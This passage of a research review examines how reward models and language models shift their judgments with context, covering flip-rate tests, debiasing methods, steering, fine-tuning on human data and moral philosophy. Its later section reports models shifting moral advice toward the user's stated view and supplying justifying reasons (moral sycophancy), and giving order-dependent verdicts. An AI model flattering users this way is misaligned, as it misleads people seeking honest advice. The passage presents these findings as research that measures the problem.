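|g(c) − ĝ(ĉ)| ≤ |g(c) − ĝ(c)| + |ĝ(c) − ĝ(ĉ)|

The total error is at most the error the model would make given the right context, plus the error from inferring the wrong context.

In the medicine example, people's gap is 0.41 for the child and −1.39 for the stranger. Suppose a reward model's gaps are 0.20 and −1.20. A user asks about their own child without saying so, and the model assumes the patient is a stranger. The total error is 0.41 + 1.20 = 1.61, of which 0.21 comes from misjudging the child's case and 1.40 from assuming the wrong patient. Asking who the patient is would help this model much more than further training on comparisons.

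If several contexts z are possible, with true probabilities p(z) and estimated probabilities p̂(z), the same steps give

total error ≤ Σ p(z) · |g(z) − ĝ(z)| + Σ |ĝ(z)| · |p(z) − p̂(z)|

This version assumes that the right gap for an ambiguous prompt is the average of the gaps in each context, weighted by how probable each context is. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that standard training doesn't produce this average. If the patient is equally likely to be a stranger or the child, the average gap is −0.49, but a reward model trained on the mixed comparisons learns −0.41.

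The term |ĝ(c) − ĝ(ĉ)| is the size of the model's own shift between the two contexts. It is zero for a model that ignores context, however badly it guesses, and all of its error then appears in the other term. A small inference error therefore doesn't show that the model guesses well.

A user's past choices can help a model predict which answers that user will prefer. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label comparisons as five invented users would, then infer each user's profile from some of those labels. The RPR-trained model matched the labels 52.8% of the time with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two comparisons, 76.2% with one inferred from 32, and 80.3% with the actual profile.

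### Reversing a user's past choices

A model that learns from a user's past choices should predict the opposite if those choices are reversed. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reward models that read four of a user's past comparisons before predicting a new one. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some or all of the past comparisons without changing the text of the answers. They kept a swap only if every simulated user who fitted the altered history would now prefer the other answer in the new comparison, so a perfect model would always change its prediction.

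On average, the models changed only 14.05% of the predictions they had originally got right. They made some use of the history. On one dataset, including it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%, but the model got only 53.3% of new comparisons right. Wang and colleagues suspect that such models rely on shortcuts, such as recognising which questions the user had asked before, instead of learning what the choices mean. Telling the Qwen model to pay attention to the labels raised its flip rate from 6.8% to 9.0% on one dataset but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% on another.

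Their alternative is test-time training, which adjusts some of the model's weights to the user's history just before it scores new answers. Each past comparison changes a weight matrix W by

ΔW = η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction associated with higher scores, and η sets the size of the step. New answers that resemble the chosen one then score higher. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, which reverses the sign of the update. For a simplified model with one adapted layer, Wang and colleagues prove that reversing every label changes the score gap by an equal amount in the opposite direction.

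With this method, the average flip rate rose to 77.81%. The Qwen model's accuracy on new comparisons rose from 53.3% to 75.4% on the dataset with two kinds of user, from 60.5% to 64.0% with four kinds, and from 51.1% to 61.3% on a dataset with more varied users.

An equal and opposite change doesn't always reverse the prediction. If the gap is 0.5 before the model uses the history and the history adds 0.8, the gap becomes 1.3. The reversed history makes it −0.3, so the prediction flips. If the gap starts at 1.0 and the history adds 0.3, the reversed history only lowers it to 0.7, so the prediction stays the same.

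The comparison between 14% and 78% may exaggerate how badly reward models use past choices in general. The models that read the history as text were often close to guessing, so many of their correct predictions were probably lucky, and there was little reason to expect those predictions to flip. Both models were also small, with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters. The users were simulated, and in two of the datasets each user always prefers the answer that scores higher on one quality, such as honesty, while real people weigh several.

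### Picking out the circumstance that matters

A model that responds well to a relevant fact may still miss it in a long description. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six models a user profile with four style preferences and about 200 statements of the user's values, based on the World Values Survey. The models then chose which of two answers the user would prefer. The best models were right less than 75% of the time with the full profile, but more than 99% with only the relevant facts.

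The figure is 99% partly because the researchers kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when it saw just the relevant facts. Still, the same comparisons became much harder when the rest of the profile was included, so irrelevant information clearly interfered. When a user's values favored one answer and their preferred style favored the other, the models tended to choose the answer that matched the style.

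A changed verdict does not by itself show that a model used the right information. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that on one dataset, language models acting as judges kept their verdict on more than 70% of samples when given new context. They also changed their verdicts similarly for relevant and irrelevant context. Reversal tests therefore need control edits, just as tests of moral judgment do.

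### Training on edits that should make no difference

Developers can also use edits to teach a reward model what to ignore. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, edit the preferred answer in ways that should not affect its quality, such as removing headings, cutting repetition or replacing flattery with neutral wording. The prompt and the rejected answer stay the same. If the score gap changes a lot, or the edited answer falls below the rejected one, the model is probably relying on style for that comparison, so training gives the comparison less weight:

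weight = max(0.1, 1 − s)

where s is the average change in the gap plus a penalty for reversed rankings. A comparison whose gap changes by 0.4 on average, with no reversals, gets a weight of 0.6.

Liu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models this way. The smaller model's score on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark, rose from 69.0% to 73.1%, and from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hardest part, where style is a poor guide to quality. The larger model gained less, rising from 72.2% to 74.2% on RM-Bench and from 67.9% to 68.0% on RewardBench 2. Calculating the weights once before training, instead of updating them throughout, reduced the smaller model's RM-Bench score to 66.4%. Using the edited answers as extra training comparisons also made the results slightly worse.

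DynaCF never changes the context, so it can't teach a model when its judgment should change. It could even weaken changes that people would want. For example, a worried parent may need a reassuring tone that a pharmacist would find tiresome, and a method that always treats tone as superficial may give less weight to the comparisons that show this difference.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of lesson in a method called Crome. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one respect that matters, such as accuracy, and the reward model learns to detect the difference. Crome then attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and trains the model to score them equally. The model would learn, for example, that neither pineapple essay is a better answer to a question about tax returns.

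Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 81.2% to 87.8% with Gemma-2-9B-IT as the base model. Adding any of the kinds of tied pair that the researchers tried gave better results than training with the quality edits alone. The researchers assumed, without measuring it, that people would split 50–50 between two irrelevant answers, but people might prefer one of them, since it may be shorter or clearer.

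### Why reversals teach direction but not size

If a dataset labeled "no" as the better answer for the stranger and "yes" as the better answer for the child, both reward models in this table would get every comparison right.

| | Gap for the stranger | Gap for the child | Predicted support for yes | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −1.39 | 0.41 | 20% → 60% | 40 points |
| Cautious reward model | −0.10 | 0.10 | 48% → 52% | 5 points |
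| Extreme reward model | −4.00 | 4.00 | 2% → 98% | 96 points |

Training on these labels favours the extreme model. The penalty for the child's case is −ln σ(g), where g is the gap. It falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.02 at a gap of 4, and continues to fall as the gap grows. Training therefore widens the gap until something else stops it, such as a limit on training time.

The labels lose the size of the shift because there is only one for each context, not because each label is a simple choice between yes and no. If 100 people judged the child's case and 60 chose yes, the average penalty would be

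−0.6 · ln σ(g) − 0.4 · ln(1 − σ(g))

which is smallest when σ(g) = 0.6, or g = 0.41. In general, a reward model trained on the share of people who prefer an answer learns to predict that share. The three uses of edited contexts differ in the shares that they set as targets.

| Change to the case | What it teaches | Target support for yes |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger becomes child, one label each | Reverse the preference | 0% → 100% |
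| The medicine's packaging changes colour | Leave the preference alone | 20% → 20% |
| Stranger becomes child, many people asked | Move the preference by the human amount | 20% → 60% |

Like flip rates, reversals don't capture any shift that leaves the majority's preference unchanged. A reward model trained only on clear reversals gets no examples of circumstances that matter a little, so it may treat every new fact as decisive.

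### What graded data would need

Developers can already train on the share of raters who prefer each answer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) replaces a single winner with an estimate, such as a 70% chance that one answer is better. The estimate can come from several raters' votes. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* counts a tie as half a vote for each answer. If 12 of 20 people choose yes, 6 choose no and 2 call it a tie, the share for yes is (12 + 1) / 20 = 65%.

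To teach a model how much judgments shift, a dataset would need the share of people who chose each answer for every version of a case. The two answers must be worded identically across versions, so neither can mention a detail that changes, such as "your daughter". Each person should see one version, chosen at random, and the dataset should record how many people judged each version and how they voted. It should include some control edits, and several degrees of closeness, such as a neighbour and a cousin, so that a model can learn how support rises between the extremes.

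This would take a lot of judgments. Measuring a shift from 20% to 60% with a standard error of 5 points requires (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.05² = 160 people per version, or 320,000 judgments for 1,000 cases with two versions each. Training could use far fewer people per case, because chance errors tend to cancel over many similar cases, but a test set needs enough people to measure each shift well. Sauter and Schirmer's dataset has suitable pairs of cases, but human answers for only a small sample of them.

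Shares measure how many people prefer an answer, not how strongly they prefer it. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill (2025) proves that no method using only choices between answers can reliably identify the model that people would like best overall. For instance, such choices don't show whether correcting a fact in one answer is worth more than improving the style of another. Whitfill therefore collected 25,000 judgments based on how much people would be willing to pay. Measuring change agreement requires only shares, but a developer deciding which mismatches to fix first would also want to know how strongly people feel.

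### Whose shifts the data record

When a language model writes and labels the items, the dataset may record how the model's judgments change rather than how people's do. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo gave kinship no weight. It would be unlikely to write an item in which kinship reverses the preference, and would probably reject one if it did. The remaining items could still pass a human check with 97% agreement, because the check covers only items the model accepted. To find the changes in human judgment that the dataset misses, people would also have to judge a sample of the rejected items and write some items of their own.

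The human check on RPR was also small, and the researchers did it themselves. It supports the direction of the preferences in the dataset, but checking their size would require the share of people who preferred each answer, which the dataset doesn't include.

The items may also be easier than real cases. In the pineapple example, one criterion specifies "nutritional facts and historical data", and the matching essay uses the words "nutritional" and "historical", so a reward model could get this right by matching words. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge making the preferences rather easy to judge once the context is known, to avoid invalid items. High accuracy on RPR is therefore weak evidence that a model would give "my daughter" due weight when neither answer mentions family.

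A model's labels can depend on how researchers ask for them. GPT-4 Turbo labelled the comparisons for the five invented users by reading both answers together and reasoning about the user's profile. When it later scored each answer separately, without reasoning, its scores agreed with those labels only 73.8% of the time. The RPR-trained model matched GPT-4 Turbo's labels more often.

The problem would be worse for graded data, because the model would also determine the size of the shift. On Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, models shifted only about half as far as people when a stranger became someone close. A reward model that learned perfectly from such labels would under-react by the same amount, and a test set labelled the same way would not detect the error. A language model can still save a great deal of work by drafting the cases and answers, as long as the shares come from people.

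## Making a model respond more or less to circumstances

A developer who finds that a model gives kinship too little weight could train it on reversed preferences, but these would teach it which way its judgments should shift, not by how much. Other methods can make a model more or less responsive to circumstances, though few researchers have checked whether they bring its shifts closer to people's. Before using any of these methods, it helps to know how the usual training has already affected the model.

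### What ordinary post-training does

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Post-training, which includes the training on human feedback described earlier, turns it into an assistant. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict what people do in games.

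The researchers gave each model the rules of a game and its history up to a real participant's decision, then recorded the probability it assigned to each choice. The 10,050 decisions came from bargaining, price negotiation, repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and a game in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller. The base model's probabilities correlated better with people's choices than the post-trained model's did in 213 of 235 comparisons, a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. When both versions received identical prompts, the ratio was still about 5 to 1 in favor of the base models, so prompt format doesn't explain the result.

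Post-trained models did better where people behave more as norms and textbook theory prescribe. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won the first round 61 to 32 but lost the later rounds 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training moves a model's predictions towards behaviour that people approve of, and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop as a game goes on.

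This is relevant to shifts because the history of a game is a circumstance. A buyer who has caught the seller lying twice will probably respond differently to the next offer. But the decisions differ in many ways at once, so no pair isolates a single change, and a correlation can be high even when the shifts are the wrong size. The models were also predicting other people's choices rather than giving their own verdicts.

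Theory gives a more exact idea of what post-training can do to a shift. Developers commonly train a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour. If training fully succeeds, then

P(y | x) after ∝ P(y | x) before × exp(r(x, y) / β)

where r is the reward model's score and β is the strength of the penalty. For a choice between yes and no, with g(x) again the gap between their scores, this becomes

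log-odds of yes after = log-odds of yes before + g(x) / β

and the shift between the stranger and the child is

shift after = shift before + [g(child) − g(stranger)] / β

If the reward model favours "no" equally in both cases, the last term is zero and the shift in log-odds stays the same, but it may be much smaller in percentage points. Suppose a base model approves of smuggling the medicine 40% of the time for the stranger and 60% for the child, and post-training lowers the log-odds by 3 in both cases. Approval falls to 3% and 7%, so the shift shrinks from 20 points to 4, although kinship has the same weight as before. If the reward model's gap changes with kinship, post-training can enlarge the shift, cancel it or reverse it.

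Post-training doesn't always make a model more rigid, either. Sauter and Schirmer found that, of the three models discussed earlier that share a pretrained ancestor, OpenHermes and Zephyr reversed their verdicts more often than Mistral-7B-Instruct and were less often close to undecided on the original dilemmas.

### Recommendations under business pressure

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) studied how far a company can change the recommendations of an AI it buys. The feasible set is the range of recommendations that a customer can still get from a model through prompting after its developer has trained it.

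Park wrote 20 business decisions, each with a cautious option and one that favours the company's other aims. In one, tests at a food factory show contamination that is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. Park worded each decision neutrally and with three kinds of pressure towards the less cautious option: duties to shareholders, looming bankruptcy, and competition. Park asked each model 50 times per version and counted a reversal when a model that had favoured the cautious option chose it less than half the time under pressure.

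To express how hard a reversal is, Park treats the developer's training as a budget for moving away from the neutral answer. The budget limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the model picks the cautious option with probability p₀ under neutral wording, bringing it down to 50% takes a budget of at least

−½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)]

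This is 0 when p₀ is 50%, 0.51 when it is 90%, 1.61 at 99% and 2.76 at 99.9%.

The next table covers the decisions in which each model initially favoured the cautious option. The commercial models are small and date from 2025.

| | Cautious choice, neutral wording | Cautious choice, under pressure | Change in points | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 58% | 43% | −15 | 20 of 30 |
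| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 92% | 82% | −10 | 5 of 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 74% | −26 | 15 of 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 98% | −2 | 1 of 60 |

Park concludes that post-training makes a model much less able to change its recommendation in response to legitimate pressures. The reversals support this, but the sizes of the shifts do not. GPT-5 mini moved further in percentage points than the base Llama model but reversed far less often, because it started from 100%. In log-odds, the average shifted by about 0.9 for the post-trained Llama and about 0.6 for the base model. These figures are rough because they come from averages over different sets of decisions, but they suggest that post-training made reversals rarer mainly by moving Llama's starting point.

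Chance probably also explains some of the base model's reversals. An estimate from 50 answers has a standard error of about 7 percentage points near 50%, so a model whose true rate is close to 50% will sometimes appear to reverse its judgment even when circumstances have no effect on it.

The threshold does not measure the size of a model's budget. Llama's post-trained version always chose the cautious option in seven of the 20 neutral cases and never reversed in those seven. GPT-5 mini always chose it in all 20, yet reversed in response to a quarter of the pressures. Reversals also depended on the kind of decision. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty, but on decisions affecting third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed 78% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed 11% of the time.

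Park also argues that better prompting can't overcome these limits, but the experiment used three short, general prompts, and a more detailed account of the company's situation might have worked. And without human answers to the same decisions, we can't tell whether a model that reverses in 25% of cases is under-reacting, since many managers would presumably also refuse to keep a contaminated line running.

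A second experiment had the two Llama models rank five groups by priority in eight decisions, such as how to cut costs. The base model put shareholders first 69% of the time and the post-trained model 28%, while customers rose from 8% to 42%. Park measured how far the average priorities were from equal weights by adding up the absolute differences, and derived another minimum budget:

½ × (distance from equal weights − tolerated distance)²

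which applies when the first distance is the larger. Post-training barely changed the distance, from 0.316 to 0.300, so it replaced one set of priorities with another that was about as uneven. The rankings show a change in levels only, because no circumstance varied within a decision.

### Steering a model's activations

Sauter and Schirmer tried to adjust responsiveness without retraining. As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations at one layer. The researchers made a vector for each of their three kinds of variation (consequences, emotion and relationships), using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

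1. They gave the model an original dilemma and its varied version, and recorded the activations h at the end of each prompt.
2. They subtracted one from the other, u = h(varied) − h(original). In the hostage dilemma, this removes much of what the two versions share, such as the gang and its leader, and leaves mostly the effect of the hostages being your family.
3. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, s = Σwᵢuᵢ / Σwᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the rise in the model's probability of breaking the rule, or zero if the probability did not rise, so dilemmas in which the variation had no effect don't count.
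4. While the model read a new dilemma, they replaced h with h + αs at one middle layer and rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α was meant to make the model more responsive and a negative α less.

They tested the vectors on 32 dilemmas they had not used to build them. The table gives the average shift towards breaking the rule, in percentage points, estimated from straight lines fitted to the results.

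| | α = −5 | No steering | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequences | −2 | 9 | 20 |
| Emotion | −11 | 2 | 15 |
| Relationships | −3 | 6 | 14 |

Steering clearly changes the model's answers, and a developer can set its strength. The researchers compared it with system prompts, which are standing instructions to a model. One prompt told the model to treat everyone as having equal standing regardless of family ties, and another told it that obligations are often deeper towards those close to us. Steering at α = 5 increased the shifts more than the prompts did for all three kinds of variation, and steering at α = −5 reduced them more than the prompts did for all but consequences. A lower shift isn't always better, since an average of −11 for emotion means that vivid suffering now makes the model less willing to break the rule. An α of about −1 would have been enough to bring that shift to zero.

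These figures compare a steered version of the varied dilemma with an unsteered version of the original. A deployed model doesn't come with that distinction, since any prompt could be either. As a control, Sauter and Schirmer also steered the original dilemmas, and approval of rule-breaking rose there at least as fast. For relationships, a developer who left the steering on for both versions would get a shift of

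(5.8 + 1.7α) − (−0.5 + 2.0α) = 6.3 − 0.3α

percentage points, which is 4.8 at α = 5 and 7.8 at α = −5. The difference is small and goes the wrong way. The other two vectors give the same pattern.

In the simple model of a judge, the vector acts more like a change in k, the weight of the rule, than a change in w, the weight of the benefit. It makes the AI model more willing to break the rule whether or not anyone close is involved. To change how much the AI model's judgment shifts with the circumstance, a developer would have to apply the vector only when the circumstance is present. This might be feasible, because a simple classifier could usually distinguish original dilemmas from varied ones using the AI model's activations.

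Steering also worsens performance on general benchmarks of knowledge, language and ethics. Sauter and Schirmer put the loss at 1–3 percentage points, though some losses were larger. The strongest steering against emotion reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.8% to 65.8%, and on the everyday moral judgments in ETHICS from 70.8% to 58.6%.

The researchers also didn't fit the vectors to human shifts. An α of nearly 4 would raise the average relational shift to about the 12 points found in the human survey, but the model might still not shift in the same cases as people. Without steering, the rank correlations between its shifts and people's were only −0.17 for consequences, 0.19 for emotion and 0.16 for relationships. The weights in step 3 come from the model's own shifts, so the vectors contain no information about where people shift more. The experiment therefore doesn't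 show that steering can make a model shift as people do, and it covers only one small model.

### Training on past experiments

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, can train a model on people's answers. Kolluri and colleagues assembled SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 social science experiments, all with nationally representative American samples. Each example gives the model a participant's demographic details, what they read or saw in their experimental condition, and a question. The model learns to produce the participant's answer.

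The researchers used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far a model's distribution of answers was from the human one in each condition. This distance is how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1, if everyone in one group answers 0.4 and everyone in the other answers 0.5, the distance is 0.1. The first column is for Qwen2.5-14B on 40 experiments that were not in its training data. The second is for Llama 3 8B on new conditions from experiments in which it had seen other conditions.

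| | New experiments | New conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.205 | 0.219 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.063 |
| Guessing every answer equally often | 0.203 | 0.180 |
| Human data resampled at random | 0.125 | 0.090 |

The distance fell by 26% on new experiments and 71% on new conditions. (The abstract of the conference version by Kolluri and colleagues gives 36% for new experiments.) GPT-4o scored 0.174 on the new experiments, which was worse than a much smaller model after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made the answers about as varied as people's. Human answers had a standard deviation of 0.192 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.154 for GPT-4o and 0.195 for a fine-tuned Llama model. The wider spread should reduce the exaggeration that comes from dividing effects by too small a standard deviation.

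These are gains in matching responses within each condition. Kolluri and colleagues did not score the differences between conditions, so a model can do very well on their measure even if its answers don't change with the condition. Suppose a message raises everyone's answer on a 7-point scale by the same amount, moving the average from 4.0 to 4.3. The two distributions are then 0.3 / 6 = 0.05 apart. A model that gives the first distribution in both conditions, and so predicts no effect, has distances of 0 and 0.05. Their average is 0.025, which is far better than anything in the table.

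This matters most for the 71% improvement. The model had already been trained on people's answers to the same questions under other conditions, and copying those answers would have worked well wherever the effects were small. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that language models can predict how a condition changes answers but get the baseline wrong, and that training on the question corrects the baseline. Both explanations fit the results. The researchers mention earlier findings that simulations exaggerate effects by 2 to 10 times. They don't test whether fine-tuning corrects this, but others could do so with the data and models they released.

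Li and Ji found that choosing a prompt because it produces realistic answers can make predicted effects less accurate. They did not test fine-tuned models and leave that question to future work.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies also train models to match human answers. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on as few as 30 human observations made simulated answers substantially more realistic, so a small pilot survey may be enough to bring the levels of simulated answers closer to human levels.

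The choice of reward can undo such gains. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), researchers trained Qwen 3.5 9B on international survey questions and rewarded each answer by the share of people in the same country who had given it. Accuracy rose from 38.4% to 47.5%, but the answers became less varied. The arithmetic explains why. If 60% of people say yes and the model says yes with probability m, its average reward is

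0.6m + 0.4(1 − m) = 0.4 + 0.2m

which is highest when the model always says yes. Like training on one label per context, this reward would therefore exaggerate a shift that changes the majority's choice and erase one that doesn't.

*Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (Ma, Liu et al., 2026) avoids this by rewarding answers that bring the model's answer frequencies closer to human ones within each demographic group. Compared with rewarding accuracy alone, this reduced the distance from human distributions by 34.5% on familiar kinds of questions and 14.6% on held-out ones, without making individual predictions less accurate. A developer could treat experimental conditions as groups in the same way, but Ma and colleagues tested the method on opinion surveys, which don't vary the circumstances.

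The closest thing to a direct test comes from Chiron, the model built to predict human behaviour that did well on standardised effects earlier. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* reports how well it predicted differences between conditions in 15 experiments it had not seen, with 45 conditions in all. The paper attributes the exaggeration described earlier in four leading general models to ordinary post-training. Chiron missed more real effects, however, detecting 20 while the other models detected 29 to 31. Counting the null results each model got right, Chiron made 34 correct calls and the others made 31 to 36. Chiron's advantage is therefore in predicting the size of effects and avoiding false alarms.

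## Which human shifts an AI should copy

Most tests so far give a model a higher score the closer its shifts in judgment are to human shifts. But people also change their judgments for bad reasons, and a test that includes those changes rewards an AI for copying them. Which shifts a test should include depends on why change agreement matters.

### The argument for testing shifts

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

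1. An AI should judge new cases as people would want it to.
2. New cases differ in their circumstances from the cases that developers test.
3. Matching people's judgments on the tested cases does not ensure good judgments once the circumstances differ.
4. So developers should also test whether the AI's judgments shift as they should.

What people want from an AI can differ from what they would do themselves. A manager who tends to favour applicants from her old university may want screening software that doesn't. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that the right amount of responsiveness also depends on the job, since a legal AI may need to keep strictly to the rules while a personal assistant may need to respect its user's relationships. The first premise therefore supports copying a human shift only where people would endorse the AI doing so.

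The second premise is true of any general chatbot, but not of a pharmacy's AI that answers only forty standard questions, since it could be tested on all of them. The premise also exposes a weakness in the argument, because a new case usually differs from a tested one in several circumstances at once, and GPT-4 reproduced interactions between circumstances less often than their separate effects. An AI that responds well to kinship and severity separately may still misjudge a case involving a gravely ill child.

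The third premise requires only that level agreement does not guarantee that a model shifts as people do. Level agreement limits the error in a shift only between cases that the developer has tested. Sauter and Schirmer's comparison also supports the premise, because models that agreed strongly with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people do, although the human survey covered only 20 dilemmas.

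The third premise also counts against the conclusion. Just as matching people's judgments on tested cases doesn't ensure good judgments elsewhere, matching their shifts on tested pairs doesn't ensure good shifts elsewhere. But a shift shows how much weight a judge gives a circumstance, and that weight may carry over to other cases where the circumstance appears. Researchers could check this by taking models that match people's judgments equally well on one set of cases and seeing whether those that better match people's shifts there also judge a second set better. If they don't, there is much less reason to test shifts.

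The conclusion is that an AI's judgments change with circumstances as they should. Showing that they change as people's do is enough to establish this only if people's judgments change for good reasons, and often they don't.

### Relevant differences

A judge can cite kinship as a justification, though perhaps a poor one, by saying "I approved because the patient was her daughter". Saying "I approved because you mentioned the daughter last" or "I approved because I was in a good mood" doesn't justify the decision at all.

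This contrast rests on what the philosopher R. M. Hare called universalizability, the principle that two cases that deserve different moral judgments must differ in some relevant way. If an AI approves of smuggling for the child and not for the stranger, some difference must justify that, and the AI should judge the same way wherever that difference recurs and nothing else relevant has changed. The principle counts against judgments that shift with order or wording, since the case itself stays the same. But it doesn't settle which differences are relevant, and someone who approves of smuggling for patients of one race and not another can also point to a difference.

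Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, thinks it is a mistake to draw up a list of relevant circumstances and test for those. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the most defensible version of the view is that there may be some moral principles, but sound moral thinking does not depend on them, and they are at best crutches. Dancy's main argument is that a feature can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you, but it no longer is if I find out that you stole it from a library.

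The effect of kinship also depends on the situation. It is a reason to help when a child needs medicine, but a reason for an official to step aside when her son is bidding for a contract she is awarding. Even the colour of the medicine's packaging, suggested earlier as a control edit, would matter if the patient used it to tell two medicines apart.

A particularist can accept that cases judged differently must differ in some relevant way and still deny that anyone can list the relevant differences in advance. W. D. Ross held a position in between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* explains, he thought general principles state duties that a more important duty can outweigh, and he saw no use in exceptionless principles about what to do overall. The simple model of a judge fits his view because its weights w and k are the same in every case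 and only the verdict varies. For Dancy, w itself can change, and even become negative, depending on the rest of the case.

Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, replies that some reasons do seem constant. For instance, the fact that an act makes an animal suffer always seems to count against it. If Crisp is right, testers can rely on a few shifts going in the same direction everywhere, but if Dancy is right, they have to check each shift in each kind of case. I expect careful testers on either side to use roughly the same method, varying a circumstance across several settings and asking people in each one whether it matters. An AI that favours family over strangers when giving out medicine, but strangers over family when awarding contracts, should not lose marks for inconsistency.

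For some human shifts, it is hard to tell whether an AI should copy them. People are less willing to sacrifice one person in the Footbridge dilemma, where they must push someone onto the tracks, than in the Trolley dilemma, where they act from a distance. Some philosophers think this difference matters morally, for instance because pushing someone uses them as a means. Others think that physical contact merely provokes an aversion. *A moral Turing test* reports that two older OpenAI models reproduced the effect. Whether that is a success depends on whether the difference matters morally, which philosophers haven't settled.

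Vivid descriptions raise a similar doubt. In Sauter and Schirmer's hostage dilemma, a recording of terrified screams may show people how badly the hostages are suffering, or it may only upset them. Adding a third version, with just a plain statement that the hostages are terrified and in pain, could help separate the two effects. If approval of killing the gang's leader rises as much with the statement as with the screams, people are responding to the information. If it rises only with the screams, mood is the more likely cause, although a vivid description may also help people take in something they had already been told.

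### Shifts that should be close to zero

Tennant and colleagues tested whether a model's moral advice shifts towards what the user already thinks. In some of their 48,000 simulated conversations, the model's first reply was always a question about what the user thought they should do, and the user answered that they either should or shouldn't take the action. The user then gave the same reasons for and against as in the other conversations. Another model scored each final answer from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

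GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by 0.04 to 0.13 on average, or 2–6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 did not move significantly. Shifts in single dilemmas were sometimes much larger, up to 1.5, or three quarters of the scale. A relevant new fact moved the models' answers by up to 0.66 on average, about five times the largest average effect of the user's opinion.

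The models that yielded more to the user's opinion also used more language that justified the user's preferred choice, such as by helping the user go ahead with a clear conscience. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy. Someone who read only one conversation would see a verdict with reasons that fit it, and could not tell that the model would have given different reasons if the user had held the opposite opinion.

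Claude was steady, but it also responded least of the models to relevant facts, moving by up to 0.4 in everyday dilemmas. In dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, new reasons in favour of acting moved it by only 0.15, though it remained receptive to reasons against acting. A model can resist pressure partly because it is slow to change its judgments in general. Claude's resistance to reasons for acting may be intended, if its developer wants an AI agent to be slow to take drastic action.

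The user's opinion is sometimes relevant too. If someone asks whether to spend a free weekend with a friend or a sibling, the answer depends largely on what they want, which isn't so if they ask whether to conceal a danger from other people. Tennant and colleagues aim for a model that understands the user's preferences and still gives the best arguments available, but their test counts any movement towards the user's view as a failure.

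In the same study, reversing the order of the two reasons changed 13–22% of judgments. Models gave more weight to whichever reason came second, though the effect was significant only when the reasons came in separate messages. Tennant and colleagues compare a verdict that depends on order to a claim that 3 + 1 is 4 but 1 + 3 is 5. That comparison seems too strong to me here, because the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. If the two options are about equally good, neither verdict has to be wrong. But the model still misleads its user when it firmly recommends one option and would have recommended the other just as firmly if the reasons had come in the opposite order.

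Some changes of verdict are also noise. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* measured this by asking four models that are now old (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) the same question again. The questions were about 2,939 personal conflicts from the Reddit forum where readers judge who was in the wrong.

| What changed | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
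| Nothing, the model judged the story again | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% |
| The story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| The instructions for giving a verdict | 32.4% |

Trivial edits to a story changed verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story changed them more, as did instructions such as explaining first and giving the verdict afterwards. The measured effect of instructions may be somewhat higher than in ordinary use, because it comes from a smaller sample with equal numbers of each verdict. GPT-4.1 had blamed nobody in a quarter of those stories, and such verdicts were the easiest to change.

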